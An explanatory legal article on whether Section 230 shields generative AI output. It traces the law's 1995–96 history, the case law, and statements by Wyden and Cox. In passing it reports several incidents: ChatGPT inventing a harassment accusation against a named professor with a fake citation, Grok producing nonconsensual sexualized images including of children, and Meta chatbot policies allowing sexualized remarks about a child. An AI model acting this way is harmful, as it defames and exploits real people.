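# Ron Wyden and Chris Cox on Whether Section 230 Covers Generative AI

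## What does Section 230 say, and what did its authors want in 1996?

Section 230 is a United States law (47 U.S.C. § 230) that protects websites and other online services from liability for content that other people provide. Congress enacted it in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. Under Section 230, a restaurant owner defamed in an online review can sue the reviewer but usually not the site that carries the review. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, said in 2023 that it does not cover what generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce in response to a prompt. Their argument depends on the provision's wording and its history in the mid-1990s.

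Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Chris Cox, a California Republican, wrote Section 230 while serving in the House of Representatives. Wyden is now a senator. Cox sat in the House for 17 years and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2005 to 2009, according to FIRE, a free-speech organization that interviewed him on its podcast.

### Two New York rulings

Before 1996, an online service's exposure to libel suits depended on whether a judge thought it was more like a newspaper or a bookseller. Courts generally hold a newspaper responsible for a libel it prints, even if an outsider wrote it. A bookseller is usually not liable if it had no reason to know what was in the books. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, then one of the two leading online services, like a bookseller. CompuServe did not screen what reached its subscribers,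 and the court held that it was not liable as a publisher.

Prodigy, its main competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened for obscenity, and staff who could delete a message in an emergency. When an anonymous user wrote on one of its financial bulletin boards that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was run by crooks, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million for defamation. Prodigy argued that it could not edit the more than 60,000 messages posted each day. In May 1995 the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher because it had tried to exercise some control over what users posted.

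The two rulings discouraged services from moderating content, because a service that removed some offensive material became liable for whatever it missed, while one that reviewed nothing was protected. Cox (2020) recalled in *The Origins and Original Intent of Section 230* that news reports of the Prodigy case prompted the bill, and that no company or lobbyist had asked for it.

### The House debate of August 1995

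Cox and Wyden were also responding to the Senate. In June 1995 senators voted 84 to 16 for the Communications Decency Act, a proposal by James Exon of Nebraska that would have made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where minors could see it. Cox and Wyden offered their bill as a different way to protect children. It would leave filtering to parents and the services themselves, and stop the law from punishing services that tried to filter.

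Their amendment reached the House floor on 4 August 1995. Nobody claimed the ten minutes reserved for an opponent, so Wyden used them. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), Cox said the amendment had two purposes. It would protect "computer Good Samaritans", meaning services that screen offensive material for their customers, from the kind of liability Prodigy had faced. It would also make it national policy that the federal government should not regulate content on the Internet. Cox called the existing incentive "backward" and warned against a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. Wyden brought blocking software to the chamber to show that parents could already buy it at a reasonable price.

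Other members spoke mostly about the volume of material online and the liability of carriers. Bob Goodlatte of Virginia said that no service could edit the thousands of pages arriving every day from all kinds of sources. Zoe Lofgren of California compared Exon's approach to making the mailman liable for the contents of a plain brown envelope. Edward Markey of Massachusetts supported the amendment but worried that its ban on regulation by the Federal Communications Commission reached beyond content. The House then adopted the amendment 420 to 4.

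That margin is good evidence that members wanted to undo the Prodigy ruling, but weaker evidence for Cox's later account of the vote as a rejection of Exon. According to an alert circulated at the time on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1995), the House accepted a long package of amendments the same day that contained "Exon-like speech crimes", and the Cox-Wyden amendment left those untouched. Many members voted for both, although the speech provisions were probably not why most members supported the package, according to the alert, since they were among some forty unrelated changes.

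Nobody in the debate mentioned content written by a machine. Members worried about what people posted, such as pornography, obscenity, or a libel on a bulletin board, and they discussed software as a means of blocking it. The closest reference is a definition in the amendment's text that lists "generating" information among many computing functions, alongside storing, processing and retrieving it. No member remarked on the word, and Congress left that definition out of the final Section 230. The debate is therefore evidence of general aims, which can support different arguments about AI, but it doesn't directly settle whether the law covers it.

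### The wording Congress enacted

House and Senate negotiators settled the final text over the following months. They kept both Exon's provisions and the Cox-Wyden amendment and put them under one title, which is why people still call the law "Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act". President Clinton signed the package on 8 February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules the next year but left Section 230 in place.

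The core of Section 230 is a 26-word sentence that forbids treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service, system or software provider that lets multiple users reach a computer server, and courts apply the term to ordinary websites. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or affect intellectual property law.

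The word "another" limits the sentence to information that comes from someone other than the service. The version that the House passed in August 1995 referred to information provided by "an" information content provider, which, read literally, might have included the service itself. Congress's January 1996 conference report classed the negotiators' change among "minor modifications", but its account of the section's purpose fits the new word well. According to the report, one specific aim was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and similar decisions that had treated services as publishers or speakers of "content that is not their own".

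The protection therefore depends on who counts as an information content provider. Congress defined the term as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part," for the creation or development of information provided online. A service can be both an interactive computer service and an information content provider, so courts have to decide separately for each piece of content whether the service was a provider of it. For example, Section 230 protects a newspaper from a suit over a reader's comment beneath an article on its website, but not from a suit over the article, which its own staff wrote. If an editor rewrites the comment so that an innocent remark becomes a libel, the paper is at least partly responsible for the libel and loses protection for it.

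The negotiators also added a term that the House had not debated, "access software provider". It means a provider of software or tools that do any of the following:

- filter, screen, allow or disallow content;
- pick, choose, analyze or digest content;
- transmit, receive, display, forward, cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize or translate content.

Such a provider counts as an interactive computer service, so a company can do a lot to other people's material, including sorting and translating it, and remain eligible for protection. The conference report gives the modest example of proxy servers, which keep copies of popular web pages so that they load faster. But a provider of search or translation tools that also helps to create the content at issue is an information content provider for that content. The 26 words cover only what "another" provided, so they don't protect the company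 for content it helped to create.

There is a wrinkle in the drafting. Elsewhere in the same Act, in the part that came from Exon, Congress defined "access software" with nearly the same list of functions but limited it to tools "that do not create or provide the content of the communication". The conference report explained that this definition separates software that actually creates or includes prohibited content from software that lets a user reach content provided by others. Section 230's own definition lacks the limiting words. Perhaps the drafters thought them unnecessary there, since the definition of an information content provider already did that work. The report does not give a reason. (Readers who look up the current U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* will find the two definitions at subsections (f)(3) and (f)(4). In 1996 they were (e)(3) and (e)(4).)

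### Material contribution and neutral tools

Congress did not define "development", and most of the hard cases have been about that word. A site that only hosts a user's post has plainly not developed it. But sites also write forms, suggest topics, rank results and send alerts, and in a loose sense all of this helps develop what users see.

The leading answer is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), decided by an enlarged panel of the federal appeals court for the western states. Two fair-housing groups had sued a roommate-matching site, alleging that it broke federal and state laws against housing discrimination. An earlier three-judge opinion in the case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), describes how the site worked. Anyone who wanted to join had to use menus to disclose their sex and whether children would live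 with them. People offering a room also had to state the sexual orientation of the household. All members then filled in a form about whom they would accept. The site used the answers to limit which listings each member could search and receive by email. For example, a woman with a child could find only listings from people willing to live with women and children.

Members could also write whatever they liked in an "Additional Comments" box. Some used it to ask for white roommates or to rule out Black Muslims.

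The 2008 court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content, and so loses protection for it, when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Lawyers call this the material contribution test. Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), a law firm advising website owners on the decision, contrasted this test with the court's idea of "neutral" tools for communicating, which leave a site's immunity intact. In a later round of the case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), the Ninth Circuit restated that the site kept its protection for the comment box but lost it for the compulsory questions, the restricted searches and the matching system.

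The ugliest statements on the site were in the comment box, but any illegality there came from the members, since the box was blank and they could write anything in it. EFF, a digital-rights group, gives such an open comment field as its example of a neutral tool. The menus forced every member to state preferences that the fair-housing groups said were illegal to state, and in the court's view this made the site something like a co-developer of the answers.

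The search system lost Section 230 protection for a similar reason. An ordinary search engine adds nothing to the discrimination when someone uses it to look for a white roommate. But Roommates.com, the court wrote in a passage quoted on the legal news site Mondaq, had "designed its system to use allegedly unlawful criteria" and obliged its members to take part. The 2007 opinion had rested on a broader ground, that the site added its own layer of information by categorizing and channeling profiles. That reasoning would have threatened almost any service with a search function, even though the statute lists searching and organizing among the things an access software provider does. The 2008 test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the site contributed to the alleged illegality.

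A site that loses immunity can still win its case. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not forbid people to choose their roommates in this way, so the site won. A service without Section 230 immunity may also have a First Amendment defense, although Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview from the Congressional Research Service, think that this would probably protect less than the statute does. The immunity mainly helps services get lawsuits dismissed early.

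### Cox's account of 2020

In an August 2020 article on the law's origins, Cox wrote that Section 230 never protected a service that is complicit, "even if only in part", in creating or developing illegal content. Congress put this intent into the definition of an information content provider, he wrote, and courts had mostly followed it. One of his examples was *FTC v. Accusearch*, in which a federal appeals court denied protection to a site that published private telephone records. Other people had supplied the records, but the site had knowingly turned private information into something for sale. He considered a 2016 ruling in favor of Backpage, a classified-ads site notorious for sex trafficking, an outlier in which the court ignored the definition.

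The statute's wording supports the claim about partial responsibility, since it includes the phrase "in whole or in part", which was already in the text that the House debated. In places, Cox went further, writing that websites have protection only if they are "wholly uninvolved" in creating or developing the content. That is stricter than the test in the Roommates.com decision, which he praised. Roommates.com had some involvement in what members wrote in its comment box, because it strongly recommended that they write a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted. The court still protected the site for those comments because it had not asked for discriminatory statements.

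Cox's article is a post-enactment statement, a legislator's explanation of a law after the vote, and American courts usually give these little weight. The members who voted in 1995 and 1996 had the text, the debate and the conference report, but not Cox's later explanation. The same caution applies to the brief that he and Wyden filed at the Supreme Court in January 2023, and to what they said about AI that year. Where Cox's account matches the earlier documents, as it does on a service's responsibility for its own content, those documents are the better authority.

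In the article, Cox read *Roommates.com* as holding that a website can help create content through "wholly automated features" built into its design, even if no employee touches the individual post. He had questionnaires and search filters in mind, and he was writing more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

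## What have Wyden and Cox said about generative AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than three months later, a Supreme Court justice suggested from the bench that Section 230 might not cover the text such a system generates. The case was about YouTube's video recommendations, but the remark started a public debate. Within a month, Wyden and Cox had both said they agreed with the justice.

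### *Gonzalez v. Google*

Wyden and Cox filed their January 2023 brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the first case in which the Supreme Court considered the scope of Section 230. Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old student from California, was killed when Islamist militants attacked Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube's algorithms had recommended Islamic State videos to some users and that Google had thereby given "material support" to terrorism. A lower court dismissed the suit, and the family appealed.

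When the court heard argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI tools now generate "poetry" and "polemics", and that these would probably fall outside the protection, according to Reuters' *YouTube case at US Supreme Court could shape protections for ChatGPT* (2023). He said such output goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, which are functions the statute lists in its definition of an access software provider. He made the remark in passing, and it has no legal force.

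The court never returned to the point. On 18 May 2023 it held unanimously in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that victims of a deadly attack on a Turkish nightclub could not hold Twitter liable under an antiterrorism law for aiding and abetting the attackers. According to WLF, a legal foundation that had filed a brief supporting broad immunity, the court then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court because the family's claims would probably fail for the same reason. It therefore did not need to decide whether Section 230 would have blocked the claims in either case. Cease and Farhi (2023), in *A No-Decision Decision*, a note for clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, pointed out that this left in place the lower-court rulings that protect algorithmic recommendations.

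### March and April 2023

By then Wyden and Cox had given their views on AI in separate statements, which The Washington Post published on 17 March 2023.

Wyden said that tools like ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion "should not be protected by Section 230". He added that "it isn't a particularly close call", a remark that the Daily Caller's *The Senate Is Considering An AI Bill* (2023) later reprinted. He argued that the law protects users, along with the sites that carry and arrange what those users post. In his view it does not shield companies from the consequences of "their own actions and products".

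Cox told the Post that to qualify for immunity, a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content". If ChatGPT creates something that a plaintiff later challenges as illegal, he said, Section 230 "will not be a defense". Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes the statement in full.

Wyden started from the difference between carrying other people's speech and selling a product, while Cox started from the definition of an information content provider. Neither qualified his position. As in his 2020 article, Cox's wording is stricter than the material contribution test, because any part in creating the content would end the protection, even a part unrelated to what made the content unlawful. This difference hardly matters when ChatGPT invents a libel, but it could matter a good deal when ChatGPT accurately repeats a libel that someone else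 published.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, a June 2023 Techdirt post arguing that Section 230 should protect AI tools, called Wyden and Cox's position somewhat surprising.

Wyden repeated his view to Reuters in April, saying Section 230's shield should not apply to generative AI tools because they "create content". Carl Szabo, general counsel of the technology trade group NetChoice, told the same reporter that AI "is not really creating anything" and only puts existing content into a different form. Cox was a NetChoice director at the time, so he was publicly disagreeing with his own organization's lawyer.

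### Cox on ChatGPT's false accusation

Both men discussed the question with Quinta Jurecic and Matt Perault on 2 May 2023, in the Lawfare podcast episode *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (2023). In their summary, the hosts describe the two men as "skeptical" that the protections apply to generative AI, a milder description than what either man had told the Post.

Cox gave his fullest explanation on 19 May, the day after the Supreme Court's decisions, in a public radio interview, Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). Asked whether Section 230 protects speech generated by tools like ChatGPT, he said it does not, given "the way that the law is written". He said the law starts from the premise that whoever creates content is liable for it, and that there was "no question" that the computer was creating some original content. He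 worried about original content combined with falsehood, which he compared to oily rags in the corner of a basement, likely to catch fire, particularly if the law somehow gave immunity to public falsehoods.

The interviewer, Meghan McCarty Carino, then asked him about a real case. The Washington Post had reported in April that ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor, by name, of sexually harassing one of his students and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article as evidence.

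Cox said that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that, in my view". He added that developers would have to recognize that existing laws, "and lots of them", would penalize them if their inventions caused harm. He was relying on ordinary law, such as libel law, to address such harm once developers had no immunity. The professor would still have to prove his case, but in Cox's view OpenAI could not use Section 230 to have it dismissed at the start.

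Later in the interview, Cox resisted the idea that platforms should answer for the truth of everything people post, because under that standard "information simply would never be posted in the first place". He would protect a social network when a user posts a false accusation and hold the user responsible, but he would not extend that protection to the company behind ChatGPT when the chatbot composes the accusation itself. He said the use of an algorithm "shouldn't confound us", since people, not algorithms, will ultimately be responsible. He did not say how responsibility might be divided between a chatbot's developer and a user who had coaxed the falsehood out of it.

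Cox expected an "enormous amount" of good from generative AI and did not want it to disappear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to a Senate subcommittee that week, and the hearing reminded Cox of the early talks about Section 230, when members of both parties were trying to understand something new and "people were humble".

Cox's phrase about how the law "is written" is typical of his and Wyden's case, which rests mostly on the words Congress enacted and the function those words serve. Neither man claims in these statements to have foreseen chatbots in 1996. Some other opponents of immunity for AI rely on what Congress had in mind. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative advocacy group, told the Daily Caller that Section 230 "was not written with artificial intelligence in mind", and concluded that Congress needed to consider what it wanted before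 granting immunity. Wyden and Cox argue that the existing text already excludes what generative AI creates, whatever anyone foresaw. Anyone can check that argument against the text, so it doesn't depend on their having written the law.

### Wyden at New America, June 2023

On 20 June 2023 Wyden spoke at an event on Section 230 at New America, a think tank in Washington. Communications Daily, a trade publication, reported that he told the audience that Section 230 shouldn't protect generative-AI content (excerpted in New America 2023). The transcript of his prepared speech, *Keynote Remarks* (2023), does not mention AI. New America's event announcement, *Section 230 and the Public Interest* (2023), lists a conversation after the keynote, and he probably made the comment then.

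The speech is still useful because in it Wyden explained the principle he applies to AI. He said the 26 words stand for "one simple proposition", that the person who creates a piece of online content is the one responsible for it. He then gave examples of claims that Section 230 does not block. One was *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a family sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In Wyden's account, the company lost protection because Snap, not a user, had created the filter. Another was a claim over an algorithm written to show a housing advertisement only to people of a certain race.

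The Snapchat example is close to Wyden's "actions and products" argument about ChatGPT, but the family in *Lemmon* complained about the design of a feature, while someone defamed by a chatbot complains about particular words. His principle covers both only if the chatbot's words, like Snapchat's filter, are the company's own.

### The joint article of September 2023

Wyden and Cox set out their position in *The authors of Section 230* (2023), published in Fortune on 7 September. They welcomed the legal certainty that came from the Supreme Court leaving the law alone. They also noted that Google and Twitter "do not have Section 230 to thank" for winning, since the plaintiffs had failed on their underlying claims.

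Wyden and Cox addressed AI in one sentence. They wrote that the law "plainly" denies protection to anyone with even a partial role in creating or developing content, and that generative AI applications such as ChatGPT, "by definition, create content", so the law would not protect them. The first claim is close to the statute's wording. The second is an assertion about technology, which they did not support further in the article. Szabo had already denied it in April.

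Elsewhere in the article, they sounded much less certain. They wrote that AI raised "new questions" about who is liable for illegal content on the internet, and that changes to Section 230 would soon seem easy compared with the "truly novel questions" that came with AI's rapid spread. They compared 2023 to 1995, when legislators faced a "great uncharted ocean", and warned that "reflexive political answers of the past will not suffice". They hoped that members of both parties would learn about the subject together, as members had in the 1990s.

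These passages are compatible, because Section 230 determines only whether a company has a special immunity. If it has none, somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable care in building a chatbot, whether a system without beliefs can be negligent or malicious, and how much blame belongs to the person who typed the prompt. These examples are not from the article, in which Wyden and Cox did not list the novel questions. On their view, Congress did not have to change Section 230 to keep it from covering ChatGPT, but might still have a lot of other work to do.

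### Cox on prompts and other uses of AI

Cox returned to the subject in his podcast interview with FIRE, recorded after the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling on Florida's and Texas's social media laws. The host, Nico Perrino, asked about AI that recommends and moderates posts. Cox said the first question is always whether the AI is creating content. He said applications like ChatGPT are "manifestly creating content" and so have no protection. Other uses might not involve "literal content creation", so he found it harder to give an answer that covered every use. This is the clearest limit he has put on his position. A system that only sorts other people's posts may well keep its protection, even if the company calls it AI.

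Perrino then raised the strongest counterargument, that because a chatbot writes only when a user prompts it and draws on other people's writing, the user and those other writers may be the real creators. Cox replied that the Supreme Court had already addressed this "in at least a rudimentary way" in *Gonzalez*. As he recalled, the court decided that a platform is not liable when the user's inputs determine what comes back and the software is "doing its level best to respond".

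That is wrong about *Gonzalez*, in which the court declined to interpret Section 230. The principle he described is also hard to reconcile with his own view of ChatGPT, which responds to users' inputs. He said he had search in mind and that the result would differ if the platform itself were speaking, so he probably did not mean to give up his earlier position. But he did not really answer the argument about prompts.

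### Wyden on Meta and Grok

Wyden made the more recent statements. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Wyden called the policies "deeply disturbing and wrong" and said that Section 230 should not protect companies' generative AI chatbots, according to the copy of the report at Capitol Releases.

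In January 2026 Wyden applied the same view to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use on Musk's social network X. People had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or clear tape. Some of the images sexualized children. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's Senate office, adds that some showed women being abused, hurt or killed. Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, who had spoken in the 1995 House debate, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. Their request relied on the stores' own policies.

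Musk responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Wyden disagreed in an email quoted in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*, writing that AI chatbots "are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate" and that companies should be "fully responsible" for the criminal and harmful results. He called on states to hold X and Musk accountable "if Trump's DOJ won't".

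Wyden's appeal to the states, unlike an appeal to the Justice Department, depends on his reading of Section 230. Federal prosecutors could bring criminal charges whether or not the law covers Grok, but it overrides conflicting state laws. If it covered Grok's images, xAI could use it as a defense against a state's case.

A month later Wyden gave an interview to KLCC, a public radio station in Eugene, Oregon, which published it on 12 February as *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026). He said people had asked him whether Section 230 applies to deepfakes, and he had told them no, "because all the new communication is generative". The station explained his usual reasoning, that such tools create content instead of hosting what others have created. It also reported that he would like the law's coverage of tools such as Grok, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot clarified. In 2023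 he had said that the question was not close. Wanting Congress to spell out the answer is consistent with that view, but it does suggest he accepts that other people read the law differently.

KLCC also asked to interview Cox. His wife replied that he was in the hospital being treated for a recurrence of cancer.

On 26 February 2026, Wyden spoke by video at a symposium on the law's thirtieth anniversary held by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He said Section 230 "should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). As in his statement on Grok, the wording covers only what the systems generate and does not rule out Section 230 protection for AI companies' other activities.

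He also told the symposium that he and Cox had wanted to protect startups in 1996, since "the big guys can always take care of themselves". At New America in 2023, he had said the immunity matters to small companies because a service without it may still win in court, but only after many months and tens of thousands of dollars, which he called "truly ruinous". On his reading, AI startups would face the same expense. He has not said that this cost should change the answer, and nothing in his argument implies that it should, since a company that creates content is its creator whatever the company's size.

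## Does the wording of the law support their reading?

Wyden and Cox's argument about generative AI has four steps:

1. Section 230 protects a service only for information provided by "another information content provider".
2. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing a piece of information is a provider of it.
3. A generative AI system creates the text or images it puts out.
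4. The company that runs the system is therefore a provider of that output and has no protection for it.

The first two steps come almost word for word from the statute. Most of the disagreement is about the third. The fourth also doesn't follow directly from the third, because the statute's test is which "person or entity" is responsible for the content. Even if ChatGPT creates a sentence, a court still has to find that OpenAI is responsible for creating it.

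### The *Gonzalez* brief

Wyden and Cox argued for the first two steps in their January 2023 Supreme Court brief, two months before they told The Washington Post what they thought about ChatGPT. Wyden's office announced the brief in a press release, *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (2023), which stated the principle that whoever creates content is responsible for it. Wyden repeated that principle at New America in June.

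The heading of Part II.A in Wyden and Cox's brief supporting Google states that a service seeking immunity must not have "contributed to the creation or development of the content at issue". Cox's March statement, which Techdirt reprinted, repeats that heading and adds one sentence applying it to ChatGPT. He was applying a rule that he and Wyden had already endorsed, not one he made up for AI.

The same brief defended YouTube's recommendation algorithms. The Gonzalez family argued that YouTube became a content provider when its algorithms arranged and displayed other people's videos. Wyden and Cox disagreed and called Section 230 technology-neutral. This may look inconsistent with excluding generative AI, since Google would keep its immunity when its software chooses a video for a viewer but lose it when its software answers a question.

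An Islamic State video already contains everything objectionable before YouTube recommends it, and the recommendation affects only who sees it. When a chatbot writes that a professor harassed a student, and nobody had said so before, the software has created the accusation. A technology-neutral law can treat these two acts differently because protection depends on what the company did with the content, not on whether it used an algorithm. Wyden and Cox also reserved judgment on other kinds of algorithm in a footnote to the brief, so they never promised protection for everything automated.

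The statute's list of what an access software provider may do fits Wyden and Cox's reading less well. Picking, choosing and organizing leave the original words unchanged, but the list also includes "digest" and "translate", and a translation consists of words the original author never wrote. If every new sentence counted as creation, a company could offer translation but lose protection for every translation it produced. Congress probably did not intend that, so some machine-written text may count as information provided by another.

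### *Accusearch* and the word "responsible"

The brief draws on *FTC v. Accusearch*, the case about the website that sold private telephone records, for the meaning of the statute's terms. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had sued the company for an unfair business practice. Accusearch argued that it had not created or developed anything, because the records came from the telephone companies.

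The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, rejected that defense in two stages. It first asked what "develop" means. If the word meant only making something new, it would add nothing to "creation", which appears beside it in the statute. The judges traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping and compared it to developing a photograph, which brings out an image already there. On that view, Accusearch developed the records by exposing them to the public.

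Such a broad meaning could have eliminated the immunity, since any website makes information more available. The court therefore relied on the word "responsible" as the limit, reading it to imply blame. Someone who builds a highway, for example, is not ordinarily responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. The court concluded that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch met that test because it had solicited orders for confidential records and paid researchers to get them, knowing that the researchers used fraud or other illegal means.

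In their brief, Wyden and Cox read "develop" more narrowly than the court did. They had good reason to, because the court's reading, taken alone, would cover YouTube's recommendations. They also don't need the broad reading for ChatGPT, since they claim it creates content.

*Accusearch* both supports and complicates Wyden and Cox's reading. Under the decision, a company is not automatically protected because its raw material came from someone else. The court also said that a single item of information may have several providers, so a chatbot's company may have contributed to an answer even if a user or an outside author did too.

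The encouragement test is a problem for Wyden and Cox's reading, because OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to libel people and tries to stop it. The Tenth Circuit had earlier protected America Online when the company published wrong stock prices bought from a vendor. In *Accusearch*, the court explained that it had done so because America Online asked for the prices but not for the errors. An AI company could make the same argument about its chatbot's mistakes.

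However, I don't expect that comparison to succeed, because the stock errors came from the vendor. The *Accusearch* court justified its reading of "responsible" as protection for services that "independent persons" use to supply harmful content, but no independent person supplies an accusation that the software made up. The court was also interpreting responsibility for *development*. A company whose product composes the offending words could be responsible for their *creation* whether or not it encouraged the falsehood. *Accusearch* leaves that possibility open, and the fourth step of Wyden and Cox's argument depends on it.

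### The case for protecting chatbots

Jess Miers made the fullest early case against them in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, published by Techdirt in March 2023. Miers was a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, and had earlier worked on liability law on Google's public policy team, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*. The group has technology companies as partners, though Miers said they have no vote on its positions.

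Miers argued that everything in a ChatGPT answer originates with other people, because the software was trained on text that others had put online and writes nothing until a user types a prompt. It then predicts a plausible continuation. Miers therefore compared it to an ordinary search engine, and to the blank comment box in *Roommates.com*, for which the website kept its protection. OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests, and it has built guardrails to refuse many of them. Miers accepted that the company would probably lose protection if it programmed unlawful answers into ChatGPT.

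Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, found this convincing and asked where anyone could draw the line between Google's summaries and a chatbot's output. Google takes in many other people's pages and produces a short summary in response to a query, and courts protect those summaries. Masnick wrote in the June 2023 Techdirt post that a chatbot also takes in other people's content and produces something in response to input. He thought responsibility should rest with the people who write the prompts and those who spread the results.

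The search rulings are the main authority for this view, but they support it less than Miers suggested. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, Colin O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for himself on Google and found the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. He had never been involved in such a case. A service that lists Texas court opinions had printed his lawsuit immediately after someone else's, and Google's preview showed the two entries separated only by an ellipsis.

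Google won *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* in the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Miers described the previews as summaries, but Judge Sutton, writing for the court, described Google as reproducing text (Sutton, 2016). Its software had removed some spaces and changed the font. O'Kroley argued that the ellipsis linked him to the crime, and Sutton answered that Google had not added the ellipsis, which was already in the source. A court could therefore reach a different result when the company's own software makes the false connection.

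A ruling on autocomplete comes closer to what Miers needed. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal trial court in New Jersey considered the search terms that an engine suggests as a user types, which no single person may have written. The court still applied Section 230, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, because such a suggestion indicates only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with certain terms. So a company's software can put words next to a person's name without making the company the author of those words. But a chatbot's invented accusation is written as a statement of fact, and it may not reflect any connection that other people have already made.

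Miers conceded some of this in the comments below the article, writing that the argument about remixing other people's content "isn't the strongest". Miers preferred to argue that the user creates the content by asking for it, and did not know what would follow once an AI acted without any human prompt. The preferred argument has a difficulty too, because most questions do not contain their answers. The user of the Roommates.com comment box wrote the offensive words, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a professor has written only the question.

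### The replies

Matt Perault had published the opposite view a month before Miers. Perault, who later became head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, focused on the words "in part". In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) wrote that it is difficult to imagine that a court would not find that a language model had at least partly developed a text it drafted. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. Perault thought that summaries of search results would also be unprotected, but that a company might keep its immunity if it used the same model only to rank results or highlight passages in them.

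Perault disliked this conclusion because companies that could be sued whenever a prompt produced something risky would restrict their products, and small firms would suffer most. Perault considered deleting "in part" from the statute, so that only someone wholly responsible for content would count as its provider. Perault thought this would protect language models when they produced illegal content in response to a prompt, but would also widen the immunity for every other platform. The effect of deleting those two words is a good indication of how much the current text favors Wyden and Cox's reading.

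Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had also filed a brief in *Gonzalez*, answered the point about training data in *Sorry Sydney*. *Sorry Sydney* grants for the sake of argument that the people who wrote the training text, the AI company and perhaps the user are all co-creators of an answer. It argues that the company still loses, because a co-creator is responsible in part. It compares the company to a person who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a new video repeating their claims. That person cannot escape a lawsuit by saying "I learned it on YouTube!", and on this view neither can a company whose software has learned from the web.

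I find this the most persuasive reply, because Section 230 protects "users" in the same sentence as services. If rewording what others published were enough for immunity, anyone could repeat a libel online in their own words without liability. The comparison is weaker for a faithful translation or digest, because the statute's list gives companies some textual support there.

Public Knowledge also disagreed with Perault about policy. It observed that large restaurant chains can better afford a food-poisoning lawsuit than small restaurants can, but nobody concludes that small restaurants should be allowed to poison people. Miers would reply to this sort of argument that chatbots are unusually exposed, since a malicious user can prompt one to give an unlawful answer and then sue over it. Both points bear on what Congress should do, but they do little to settle what "creation" means.

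### From retrieval to creation

The third step treats all generative AI alike. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argued that whether Section 230 applies depends on how a company builds its product. They described a spectrum from a search engine, which retrieves text, to a "creative engine", which writes it, and thought that language models usually operate toward the creative end.

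A system that can only quote existing pages word for word has the best claim to immunity, because it closely resembles the search engines that courts have protected. But one such system, when asked what to do during a seizure, answered with the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This". Although every word came from the site, the system had reversed their meaning, and a court might hold its owner responsible for that.

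Retrieval-augmented generation is further along. These systems search for relevant pages and then write an answer based on them. Their answers resemble search previews but can include statements that appear in none of the pages. Henderson and his co-authors thought the connection to real sources might make this problem worse by making invented statements look authoritative. A model without retrieved pages usually has the weakest claim to Section 230 protection, although its output sometimes repeats its training text or material in the user's prompt closely enough to complicate the question.

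During training, AI companies often hire people to write example answers and rate the system's replies, which can make the system safer. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that this also makes the company look more like an author, while ratings from ordinary users may count as third-party content. A company could therefore strengthen its legal position by exercising less control over its model, an incentive uncomfortably close to the one the Prodigy ruling created in 1995.

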